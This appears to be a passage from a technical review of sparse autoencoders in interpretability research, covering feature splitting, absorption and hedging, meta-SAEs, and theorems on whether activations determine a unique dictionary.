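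Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel, and adding them to the smaller dictionary of 768 reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of these novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other text, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

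Reconstruction latents have to replace the old latents that carry the same information. The researchers linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeded 0.7, and then swapped whole connected groups. In some groups, one old latent was linked to two new ones, as feature splitting would predict. In others, one new latent was linked to several old ones, which suggested that it combined them. Swapping almost always reduced the number of active latents. Its effect on the error is less clear, because the paper reports in one place that swaps lowered the error on average and in another that they generally raised it. Both could be true if a few large improvements outweighed many small losses.

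Adding the novel latents first and then swapping the rest turned the dictionary of 768 latents into the one of 1,536, and repeating these steps led up to the one of 12,288. The method also worked for two of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the cutoff that separated helpful from harmful additions was lower, at 0.4. A latent whose closest match has a similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 Small but not in Gemma 2. The cutoff is a rule of thumb fitted to each pair of dictionaries, so the exact share of novel latents should not carry much weight.

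The main result doesn't depend on the exact share. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94 per cent of latents were reconstruction latents, so differences between training runs leave only a few per cent of latents without a match. By comparison, the 657 novel latents make up 43 per cent of their dictionary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, repeated the exercise with a much wider gap in size, stitching latents from a dictionary of 65,536 into one of 4,096. The share of novel latents was 73.8 per cent with a standard design, but only 33.8 per cent with a design that trains latents in a fixed order of importance. The small dictionaries were incomplete in both cases, but how incomplete they were depended on the training method as well as the network.

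A large enough dictionary might still be complete. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer without obvious limit as the ruler gets finer. The paper describes a test on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task simple enough to limit how many features could be meaningful. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew to sixteen times the number of neurons, but with the weakest penalty it kept growing at every size. So the count can level off in a simple case, but whether it does depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. In the GPT-2 Small experiments, the error was still falling the last time the dictionary doubled, from 1.21 to 1.14.

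### Taking latents apart

A dictionary could be incomplete and still consist of atomic units, just as a list of half the chemical elements contains no compounds. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" from a set of 2,304. If the original directions had nothing in common, so few meta-latents could not have reconstructed them well.

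The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its direction was approximately a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby combined meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system combined meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

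These lists resemble definitions, but they are looser than the definition of BACHELOR as UNMARRIED MAN. The list for "Android" includes Californian cities, which are not part of the word's meaning. The immunologist Paul Ehrlich was also a famous German scientist whose name begins with E, so only a connection with astronomy and electricity distinguishes Einstein from him. The meta-latents also accounted for only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the remainder may include whatever is peculiar to Einstein.

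The researchers tested whether the decompositions made sense by giving GPT-4o mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for a latent and asking it to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. But the four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen latents, so a rough match of topic would often be enough. For example, a model told only "science" and "Germany" could pick Einstein over rugby, Android and two other unrelated subjects. The result therefore shows that the meta-latents are relevant to the latents they reconstruct, but not that they are parts of those latents.

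Comparing the meta-latents with smaller dictionaries gives better support to the idea that latents are made of parts. The 2,304 meta-latents had directions very similar to those in the dictionary of 3,072 latents trained in the usual way on GPT-2's activations, even though the meta-latents were trained on a different kind of data. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Latents in the large dictionary were therefore approximately sums of latents in the small one.

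A meta-SAE analyses the decoder's weights and never runs the language model. The direction for Einstein may contain the direction for Germany even if GPT-2 doesn't use the two separately at any later step. Showing that it does would require an intervention, such as removing the German component and checking whether the model still correctly continues a sentence about Einstein's nationality. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) accepts the decomposition but adds that a latent for Einstein "may still be a good use of a dictionary element". Blended latents cause a practical problem when someone increases one to change the model's behaviour, because everything in the blend increases with it.

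### A narrower unit can be a part or a compound

Leask and colleagues use an example about coloured shapes to explain why a large dictionary would contain compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), each with its own direction. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, with two latents active each time. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, can do the same with only one active.

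| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What they stand for | red, green, blue, circle, square, triangle | red circle, red square, … , blue triangle |
| Active for a blue square | blue, square | blue square |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1, for perpendicular directions of length 1 | 2 | about 1.41 |

The nine latents have the lower sparsity penalty on either measure. (By Pythagoras, the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2, so the single active latent has an L1 of about 1.41.) A dictionary with six latents has no room for all nine combinations, so only a larger dictionary can get this lower penalty. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary would need 20 latents to represent the colours and shapes separately, or 100 to represent every combination.

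The directions for the compounds still reflect the colours and shapes that make them up. The directions for blue square and red circle have the same sum as those for blue circle and red square, since both sums contain blue, red, circle and square once each. Nine unrelated directions would satisfy equations like this only by accident. A meta-SAE uses such regularities, which is how it could recover the colours and shapes from the nine directions.

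In this example the larger dictionary is the less primitive one. *MetaSAEs* has a case that goes the other way. Levinson trained a dictionary and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large, with a penalty on any latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. An ordinary dictionary of the same size, 20,480 latents, had a single latent for the word "too". Under the penalty, one latent responded to "too" in the sense of "excessively", as in "too hot", and another to "too" in the sense of "also", as in "me too". Here the broad latent was the blend, and pressure against blends produced narrower latents. (On the larger model Gemma 2 9B, Levinson describes the results as only "directional", because the autoencoders had not finished training.)

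We can read the base64 case in two ways. If Bricken and colleagues are right about the idealized set of features, the latent for base64 in the smallest dictionary is a summary of several narrower ones. But a latent for digits in base64 could also be a compound, like the latent for blue squares, in this case of BASE64 and DIGIT. On either reading, we would expect the larger dictionary to have a narrower latent that points in nearly the same direction as the broad one, so we cannot tell from the split which reading is correct.

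The same is true of the concepts from the flurg experiment. GREEN TRIANGLE and GREEN OR TRIANGULAR both have more parts than GREEN, but the first applies to fewer cards than GREEN and the second applies to more. So we cannot tell whether a concept is primitive from how widely it applies, or whether a latent is primitive from how widely it fires. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents, but we cannot conclude from this that their latents are more or less primitive.

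Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. In their own tests, no size was best overall. When they used the single best latent in each dictionary to classify text, such as Amazon reviews by sentiment, the relation between dictionary size and accuracy varied across eight datasets.

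### Larger models, and units that come back

Leask and colleagues studied two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and noted that they had not studied very large dictionaries like those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one built on Llama. Their results are more favourable to a fixed list of features. The experiment is not a direct replication, though, because an embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, while Leask and colleagues studied token-by-token activations.

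Peng and colleagues assume that the vectors are sparse sums of atomic features. They show mathematically that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature should still recover the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones. Many latents should therefore persist as the dictionary grows. They counted a direction as persistent if every larger dictionary had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of directions were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4 per cent for the other model. When they compared latents by the texts they fire on instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

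This is compatible with the stitching results, since a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and also contain many novel ones. It is evidence against the idea that growth always replaces broad units with narrow ones. But 72.6 per cent of 4,096 is about 3,000 directions, just over 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. Their persistence is evidence about the common latents but gives very little indication of whether the other 98 per cent are atoms.

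Peng and colleagues also predicted that broad latents which disappear through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold the broad unit and the narrow ones together. They found examples among latents for the first letters of a text. The share of texts on which the latent for "a" fired changed as follows for the Gemini model:

| Dictionary size | Texts starting "ab" | Texts starting "ap" | Texts starting "as" |
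|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general latent for "a". Each of their directions combined a large component specific to the two letters with a smaller one for "a" in general. In the largest dictionary, the general latent reappeared alongside the specific ones.

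On this account, compounds ("molecules" in the paper) appear in dictionaries that are too small. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had one that responded to the verb "transform", the Transformers film franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations, and the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. In the coloured shapes example, by contrast, the compounds appear in the larger dictionary. However, the researchers used the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms when they broke down the smaller dictionaries' latents, so the analysis cannot show that the largest dictionary's latents are atomic, because it assumes they are.

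If the latents for "ab" and "ap" each contained a component for "a", their directions would be similar. Among the latents that best picked out initial letters, the median similarity between pairs fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest dictionary, where the directions were almost perpendicular. For these letters, at least, the narrow latents seem to have lost the shared component, so there would be much less shared structure for a meta-SAE to find. Nobody has shown the same for latents like the one for Einstein.

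The two sets of experiments also treated sparsity differently. Leask and colleagues kept the penalty constant, and the number of active latents hardly changed in dictionaries larger than 3,072. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in their smallest dictionaries and 128 in their largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the latent for "a" no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. In that case at least, the splitting depended on how many latents could be active at once, not just on dictionary size.

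## Does splitting come from the network or from the training objective?

Researchers train dictionaries of different sizes on activations from the same finished network, so the network is identical whether a dictionary has one latent for base64 or three. The split could still come from the network, if the network represents letters and digits in base64 separately and only the larger dictionary has room for both. But narrower latents might also lower the training loss regardless of what the network represents. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations by working out which dictionaries minimise the loss, and by testing autoencoders on data whose features they already know.

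### One latent can cost less than two

In the earlier example, latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 3 and 4 rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly, at an L1 of 7. Suppose the dictionary gains a latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. With a value of 5, this latent rebuilds the activation on its own, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 from 7 to 5. The combined latent would give a lower loss even if every later layer used the two original directions separately, because this calculation doesn't depend on what the network does with the activation.

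The same holds for any activation that would otherwise need two latents with different directions, because the sum of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their combined length. As with the coloured shapes, only a larger dictionary has room for many such combined latents.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) finds that, with enough latents, splitting can continue until every activation has its own latent, shared only with activations on the same ray. A ray here is a straight line that starts at the decoder's offset c and runs outwards. If c is zero, (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie on one ray, so the latent along (0.6, 0.8) covers both, with values of 5 and 10.

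How far splitting goes therefore depends on how many rays the data contain. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm. A language model's activations are presumably far more varied, so the theory gives little reason to expect splitting to end at any dictionary size people train. But the theory is idealised, because Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty and gives each activation the best possible latent values rather than those an encoder would compute. The proof that every local optimum is also a global one needs at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations, which is about 500 billion for a million tokens.

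Even a single quantity can produce two latents. Suppose a network represents, along one direction, a number that can be positive or negative. Latent values cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs two latents that point in opposite directions. Dorrell shows that two are always enough, and that with a small penalty one is enough if the number is at its minimum at least half the time. This explains an observation by Sun and colleagues (2025), who found opposite pairs of very active latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when the autoencoder could use negative values, even though the network had not changed, so in this case the split came from the autoencoder.

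### Two clusters and a thousand latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed data with only two features. They took two opposite points in a 100-dimensional space, each at a distance of 2 from the origin, and scattered data around them at random. The two clusters overlap so little that one can assign more than 95 per cent of the data to the correct cluster. The ideal dictionary would seem to have two latents, one pointing at the centre of each cluster. Autoencoders trained with exactly two latents found approximately this solution for a range of penalty weights.

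They then assembled a dictionary of 1,000 latents without training it. They drew 1,000 vectors at random from the same data distribution, used them as the latents' directions, and tuned only the encoder's scale for each penalty weight. This dictionary had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two latents across penalty weights, up to the point where the two ideal latents almost never fired. The researchers estimated the losses for unlimited data, so collecting more data would not reverse the result. Autoencoders they trained with many latents also ended up using many of them.

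The random scatter explains much of this. On average it contributes 100 to the squared length of each data point, while the position of the cluster centre contributes 4. The two features make up only about 4 per cent of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct, and a thousand latents can capture some of the rest. The result shows that the loss can be lower when latents describe variation that nobody would call a feature, though we do not know how much of this variation real activations contain. It does not show that random directions would give a lower loss than the true ones if the data had no scatter.

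Makelov and colleagues had started from a similar observation in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the order of the two names to work out the answer. This order has only two possible values, yet dictionaries trained on these sentences often divided it among ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common. The fragments were more alike across training runs and datasets than chance would predict. The researchers did not call this splitting a failure, because name order may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations. If so, the sparsest description differs from the one that is most useful for explaining how the model gets its answer.

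### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both stay

Many features form hierarchies. Every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors should be present only when a feature for dogs is. Dorrell derives a condition that rules out a dictionary with a latent for each feature and both latents active for a labrador, though we might expect a good dictionary to work this way.

The condition applies to each latent d in an optimal dictionary. Take all the activations for which d is off, and list the values of the other latents for each one. Divide each value by that latent's average over all the data and subtract 1, so that every activation becomes a point in a space with one dimension per latent. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition is

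−cos θ_d ∈ Conv{ z⁽ⁱ⁾/m − 1 : z_d⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 }

where z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of latent values for activation i, m is the list of averages, and cos θ_d is the list of cosine similarities between the direction of d and the directions in the dictionary. If the condition fails, some small adjustment to the latents will lower the loss.

For two latents, d and j, that are sometimes both off, the condition implies something simpler:

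1 − cos θ ≤ the largest value of z_j/m_j while d is off

Suppose j fires on one token in ten, always with a value of 1. Its average m_j is then 0.1, so z_j/m_j is 10 whenever it fires. If j ever fires while d is off, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side cannot exceed 2, so the pair satisfies the condition whatever directions the two latents have. But if d is the latent for dogs and j the latent for labradors, j never fires while d is off. The right-hand side is then 0, so the cosine similarity must be 1. The two latents would have to point in the same direction, and the dictionary could not distinguish labradors from other dogs.

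An optimal dictionary can avoid the conflict by having a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, which is feature splitting. It can also keep a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors, which is feature absorption. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "a dog, but none of the breeds with their own latent".

Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs of its more active latents. The same dictionary violated the condition on data unlike its training data, so the condition is not trivial to meet. 146 pairs failed when the dictionary was given activations from layer 4 instead of layer 8, and French and German text also produced failures. In English text, one latent fires on foreign words, as in "Le Monde Diplomatique", while others respond to ordinary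 English grammar and usually fire without the foreign-word latent. On French Wikipedia, the foreign-word latent fires so widely that some of the grammar latents fire only when it does.

Passing the test is fairly weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a single token on which "labrador" fires without "dog" can be enough to pass. In theory, optimal dictionaries contain no strictly nested pairs of latents, so the absence of such pairs from a trained dictionary does not suggest that GPT-2 lacks nested features.

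### How absorption lowers the penalty

*A is for Absorption* proves for a simple case that absorption lowers the loss without changing the reconstruction. Let u be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and v the direction of a child feature, such as "is the word 'short'". The directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent can occur alone, giving the activation u, but the child occurs only with the parent, giving u + v.

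A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much absorption there is. The parent's latent has the decoder direction u, but its encoder computes its value from u − δv, so the child's presence reduces it. The child's latent has the encoder direction v and the decoder direction v + δu. When the parent occurs alone, the latents have the values 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is u. When both features are present, the values are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

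(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

This reconstruction is exact for every δ, but its L1 when parent and child occur together is 2 − δ, which falls as absorption increases. If the parent occurs alone on 30 per cent of tokens and with the child on 10 per cent, the average L1 is 0.3 + 0.1 × (2 − δ). This falls from 0.5 without absorption (δ = 0) to 0.4 with full absorption (δ = 1), when the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present.

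The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent. Many autoencoders keep all decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the L1 just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values. The child's latent must then have a value of √2 to rebuild u + v, so absorption saves less:

| Features present | Share of tokens | L1 without absorption | L1 with full absorption | L1 with full absorption and directions of length 1 |
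|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 2 | 1 | about 1.41 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 | about 0.44 |

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the version with fixed lengths for features of any strength and extends the argument to TopK autoencoders. With full absorption, one latent covers both the parent and child, which frees one of the K places for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error.

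These proofs compare particular dictionaries and do not show that training will find the one with the lower loss. *A is for Absorption* tests this with a four-latent autoencoder trained on data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), while keeping the child's overall frequency at 5 per cent. After this change, the parent's latent stayed off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed in a mixture of the two features' directions. The two independent features were unaffected. The autoencoder had one latent per feature, so surplus latents cannot explain the absorption.

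The same study found the "short" latent, which fires in place of the general latent for "S", in a dictionary for the fourth layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers compared both latents with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled words to detect an initial "S". The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for the general latent. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information.

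When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped far more than when they switched off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" begins with "S" even though the latent for words beginning with "S" did not activate, so the exception came from the dictionary rather than the network.

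### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary that is too small can have the opposite problem. If it has a latent for the parent feature but none for the child, the parent's latent may take on part of the child's direction. Researchers call this hedging, and Shi and colleagues list it with splitting and absorption among the documented failures of sparse autoencoders.

The same frequencies show why it happens. Let the parent's direction be (1, 0) and the child's (0, 1), and give the dictionary a single latent. If the latent points along (1, 0), it reconstructs the parent perfectly when it occurs alone but misses the child completely, giving a squared error of 1 on 10 per cent of tokens, or 0.1 on average. If it points along (0.96, 0.28) instead, the error is about 0.08 when the parent occurs alone and 0.46 when both are present. The average falls to 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.46, or about 0.07,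 because the reduction in error when both are present outweighs the small error added when the parent occurs alone.

Dorrell reaches the same conclusion in general terms. An optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador" has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. But a feature that varies widely while the dog latent is off can be left out of the dictionary without distorting the dog latent.

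Hedging mixes the child feature into the broad latent, while absorption mixes the parent feature into the narrow one. Adding a latent for the child removes the cause of hedging but makes absorption possible. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries. An intermediate size will therefore not necessarily avoid both errors. Nor can one assume that the broad latents of a small dictionary are the network's own general features and that only the narrow ones are suspect.

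### What an encoder can pick out

The result depends on the encoder as well as the loss. Dorrell's theory leaves out the encoder, but Dorrell cites complementary research by Hindupur and colleagues (2025) on how the encoder's design determines which concepts an autoencoder can extract.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of data points and give exact conditions under which encoders that use ReLU can identify it. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from all the other data. No single ReLU latent can therefore pick out a cluster with other clusters all around it, however large the dictionary. Several latents may still identify the cluster jointly, if their boundaries enclose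 it and it is the only cluster on which they all fire.

Some concepts cannot be represented by any such combination. Suppose data points lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and a concept includes the points at 1 and 3 but not the one at 2. Any latent that fires at both 1 and 3 also fires at 2, so requiring several latents to fire at once does not help. But a TopK latent fires only if its score is among the K highest, so whether it fires depends on the other latents, and the region where it fires can consist of several separate pieces. Two autoencoders could therefore divide the same activations differently because of their encoders alone. These conditions describe what an encoder could represent with freely chosen weights, and training may not find those weights.

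The conditions also limit the prediction that splitting can continue until each activation has its own latent. A ReLU latent cannot fire only on an activation that lies in the middle of others, so a standard autoencoder may be unable to learn the dictionary that Dorrell's theory describes.

The length of a feature's vector also matters. In the experiment with Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues studied a part of GPT-2 Small that represents both the correct name to complete the sentence and the name that occurs twice. Removing either one changed the model's answer by a similar amount. The dictionaries often had a latent for each of the 216 possible correct names, but never more than 22 for repeated names, even with 8,192 latents available. The vectors for the correct names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, more latents for repeated names appeared. A modest difference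 in vector length therefore affected which names the dictionary captured, even though the network represented both.

### When the count levels off

The training objective does not seem to fully explain splitting. If it did, dictionaries should keep splitting whatever network they came from, but in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* the feature count for some small networks levelled off when the L1 penalty was strong enough. The networks had learned three tasks, each of which depends on whether an odd number of four particular inputs are on. An L1 weight of 0.1 stopped the growth, but 0.01 did not. At 10, the strongest setting, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

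The count in this experiment is not the number of latents. The researchers calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity and then the effective number of features,

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten equally active latents give F = 10. If one of them splits into two equal halves, F rises to about 10.7, so F reflects the splitting of common latents. But if a latent with a thousandth of the activity splits in half, F rises by less than 0.01. If F stays level, that is therefore good evidence that the main latents have stopped splitting, but poor evidence that rare ones have. The researchers also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which they say can prevent absorption, so the conditions were favourable.

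The plateau fits Dorrell's theory better than one might expect. If the loss is the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm, an extra latent can improve an otherwise optimal dictionary only if some activation lies further than λ/2 from its reconstruction. With a larger λ, more of the remaining detail is too small to justify another latent, so the dictionary can stop growing at a smaller size. On this account, the number of latents at the plateau depends on both the data and λ, and is not simply a count of the network's features.

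The plateau is harder to reconcile with the results for Gemma 2 2B. *A is for Absorption* found that first-letter features in that model split more often in sparser dictionaries, whereas in the small networks a weaker penalty led to more growth. However, the Gemma study counted the latents needed to detect a given letter, while the other study estimated a total for the whole layer. A heavier penalty probably favors covering a token with one specific latent instead of several general ones, but also discourages reconstructing small details. The balance of these two effects could differ between a language model and a network that has learned three simple tasks.

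Changes in reconstruction error are another reason to think that the objective doesn't cause all splitting. In the pure cases of combination and absorption, the error stays the same and only the sparsity penalty falls. When Leask and colleagues stitched novel latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one, the error fell by almost 10 per cent, so those latents carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. But the thousand random latents in the two-cluster experiment also captured real variation in the data. A lower error shows that a latent describes something in the activations, but we need other evidence that the network treats it as a unit.

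### What a split can reveal

For "short", that other evidence came from outside the dictionary. The probe showed that the activation contained the first letter, and the intervention showed that the model used it. Similar evidence can also support a split. In the base64 case, Bricken and colleagues found that the latent for digits made further digits less likely, while the latent for letters did not. The small language model therefore seems to distinguish digits from letters inside base64 strings, and the split was not merely a way to lower the penalty. But we would expect the same effect if the model represented BASE64 and DIGIT separately and a later step used them together, so the result doesn't show that the narrower representation is primitive.

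Some splits also do little harm to interpretation. In a dictionary for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". *A is for Absorption* found that the two together detect the letter much better than either does alone. A researcher can recognise the general feature from the pair, and may prefer the general or the split description depending on the question. Absorption makes the general feature harder to recognise, because a researcher can't guess the exceptions from the general latent's label.

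However, absorption leaves a mismatch between encoder and decoder. The encoder of the parent's latent subtracts the child's direction, while the decoder of the child's latent adds the parent's. The same paper suggests that researchers could use this mismatch to recover hierarchies, although it warns that the mismatch might have other causes. These hierarchies would partly depend on the text. When Dorrell switched from English to French without changing the model, the foreign-word latent in GPT-2 Small became the parent of several grammar latents. The mismatch can therefore suggest which features occur together in the training text, but researchers would still have to intervene, as they did with "short", to find out whether the network also uses the parent on its own.

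## Can the activations single out one correct dictionary?

Even if researchers knew how many features a network represents and trained a sparse autoencoder with exactly that many latents, several different dictionaries might fit the activations equally well. A dictionary is identifiable if enough data would rule out every other dictionary. Dictionaries that differ only in the order or scale of their latents count as the same, since doubling the length of a direction and halving its latent's values leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

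Accurate reconstruction alone cannot make a dictionary unique. If the activations lie in a plane, any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct all of them, provided that latents can be negative. The activations can single out one dictionary only if no other dictionary can reconstruct them with so few latents at a time.

### Uniqueness theorems for sparse data

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can be enough. They assume that every data point has the form y = Aa. The matrix A has one column for each of m features, and a lists the features' values, at most k of which are nonzero. The matrix must also satisfy what they call the spark condition:

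if Aa = Aa′, and a and a′ each have at most k nonzero entries, then a = a′

In other words, no data point can be written as two different sparse combinations of the true features. Given suitable data, any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs every data point from at most k of them must then equal A, up to reordering and rescaling its directions.

The earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows why. If only one feature is ever present (k = 1), every data point lies on one of three lines. A dictionary that rebuilds each point with a single latent needs a direction along each line, and these are the original three directions. If two features can be present at once (k = 2), any two directions that are not parallel will rebuild every point. The spark condition fails here because the three directions sum to zero, so w₁ + w₂ and −w₃ describe the same point.

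With randomly drawn values, the theorem holds if there are k + 1 data points for each possible combination of k features. That comes to about 665 million data points for 1,000 features with three present at a time, and more than 10¹⁸⁰ for 16,384 features with 64 present at a time. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any set of language-model activations that someone could collect.

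Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data and to dictionaries with more latents than features. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and the data contain enough examples of a suitable set of feature combinations, with each feature appearing in two of them. A dictionary of 1,100 latents that fits the data closely must then contain at least 900 of the original directions, with an error proportional to the noise. With 2,000 latents, the theorem gives no guarantee. So a researcher who doesn't know the number of features can't choose a very large dictionary and still rely on the theorem.

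Language also violates the condition that the combinations containing a given feature must have no other feature in common. For example, every combination that contains "labrador" also contains "dog". This allows absorption, which reconstructs the same activations from fewer active latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

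Other conditions may hold but have not been verified. Nobody knows the maximum number of features a token can have, or whether a language model's features satisfy the spark condition, which is NP-hard to check even for a known matrix. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not require knowing the total number of features, because it identifies the smallest set that could have produced the data. However, it still assumes that each data point contains a limited number of features and that the feature directions are almost perpendicular.

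### Recovery results for autoencoders

These theorems concern dictionaries in general and leave out the autoencoder's encoder, which has to compute the latents' values in a single step. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the encoder. In one of its examples, the first feature has value 0.5 and a dimension to itself. The second and third, with values 1.0 and 0.8, point in opposite directions along another dimension, so they partly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An optimal autoencoder with the correct directions returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for the three features. The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

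If only one feature is present at a time, features cannot cancel each other. Cui and colleagues prove that the correct dictionary is the unique optimum as features become extremely rare. The proof assumes that the features are independent and identically distributed, that there are as many latents as features, and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. A space of n dimensions has room for at most 2n such directions, so the theorem cannot apply to a network that represents more than twice as many features as it has dimensions. The theorem also requires much greater sparsity than researchers see in practice. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained had 35 to 44 active latents per token.

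*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) also considers features that rarely occur together. It shows that the correct dictionary has near-zero reconstruction error if its directions overlap little. But if there are more latents than features, other dictionaries can reach zero error too, and some of these recover none of the features.

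For example, suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each occurring alone, and the autoencoder has three latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first feature is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6), and the second is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (−0.8, 0.6). Both reconstructions are exact, although none of the latents points along a feature. A sparsity penalty would rule out this dictionary because it uses two latents to reconstruct each feature, while the correct dictionary uses one. The analysis by Tang and colleagues leaves out such a penalty. But when features are nested, a sparsity penalty favours absorption.

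Training may also fail to find the best dictionary. In another of their examples, two latents should represent two features, but one latent fires for both and the other never fires. No small adjustment to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error, so training can stall there even though a perfect solution exists.

In tests on artificial data, recovery also depends on these conditions. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions when the features were independent and equally common. On a benchmark with correlated features, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs, with about 20 active latents allowed in each.

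### Training again from a different random start

Researchers can check whether training a dictionary twice on a language model gives the same result, even though they have no way to compare it with the true dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines identifiability in this practical sense: independent training runs with unlimited data should produce approximately the same directions and values. The runs usually differ only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

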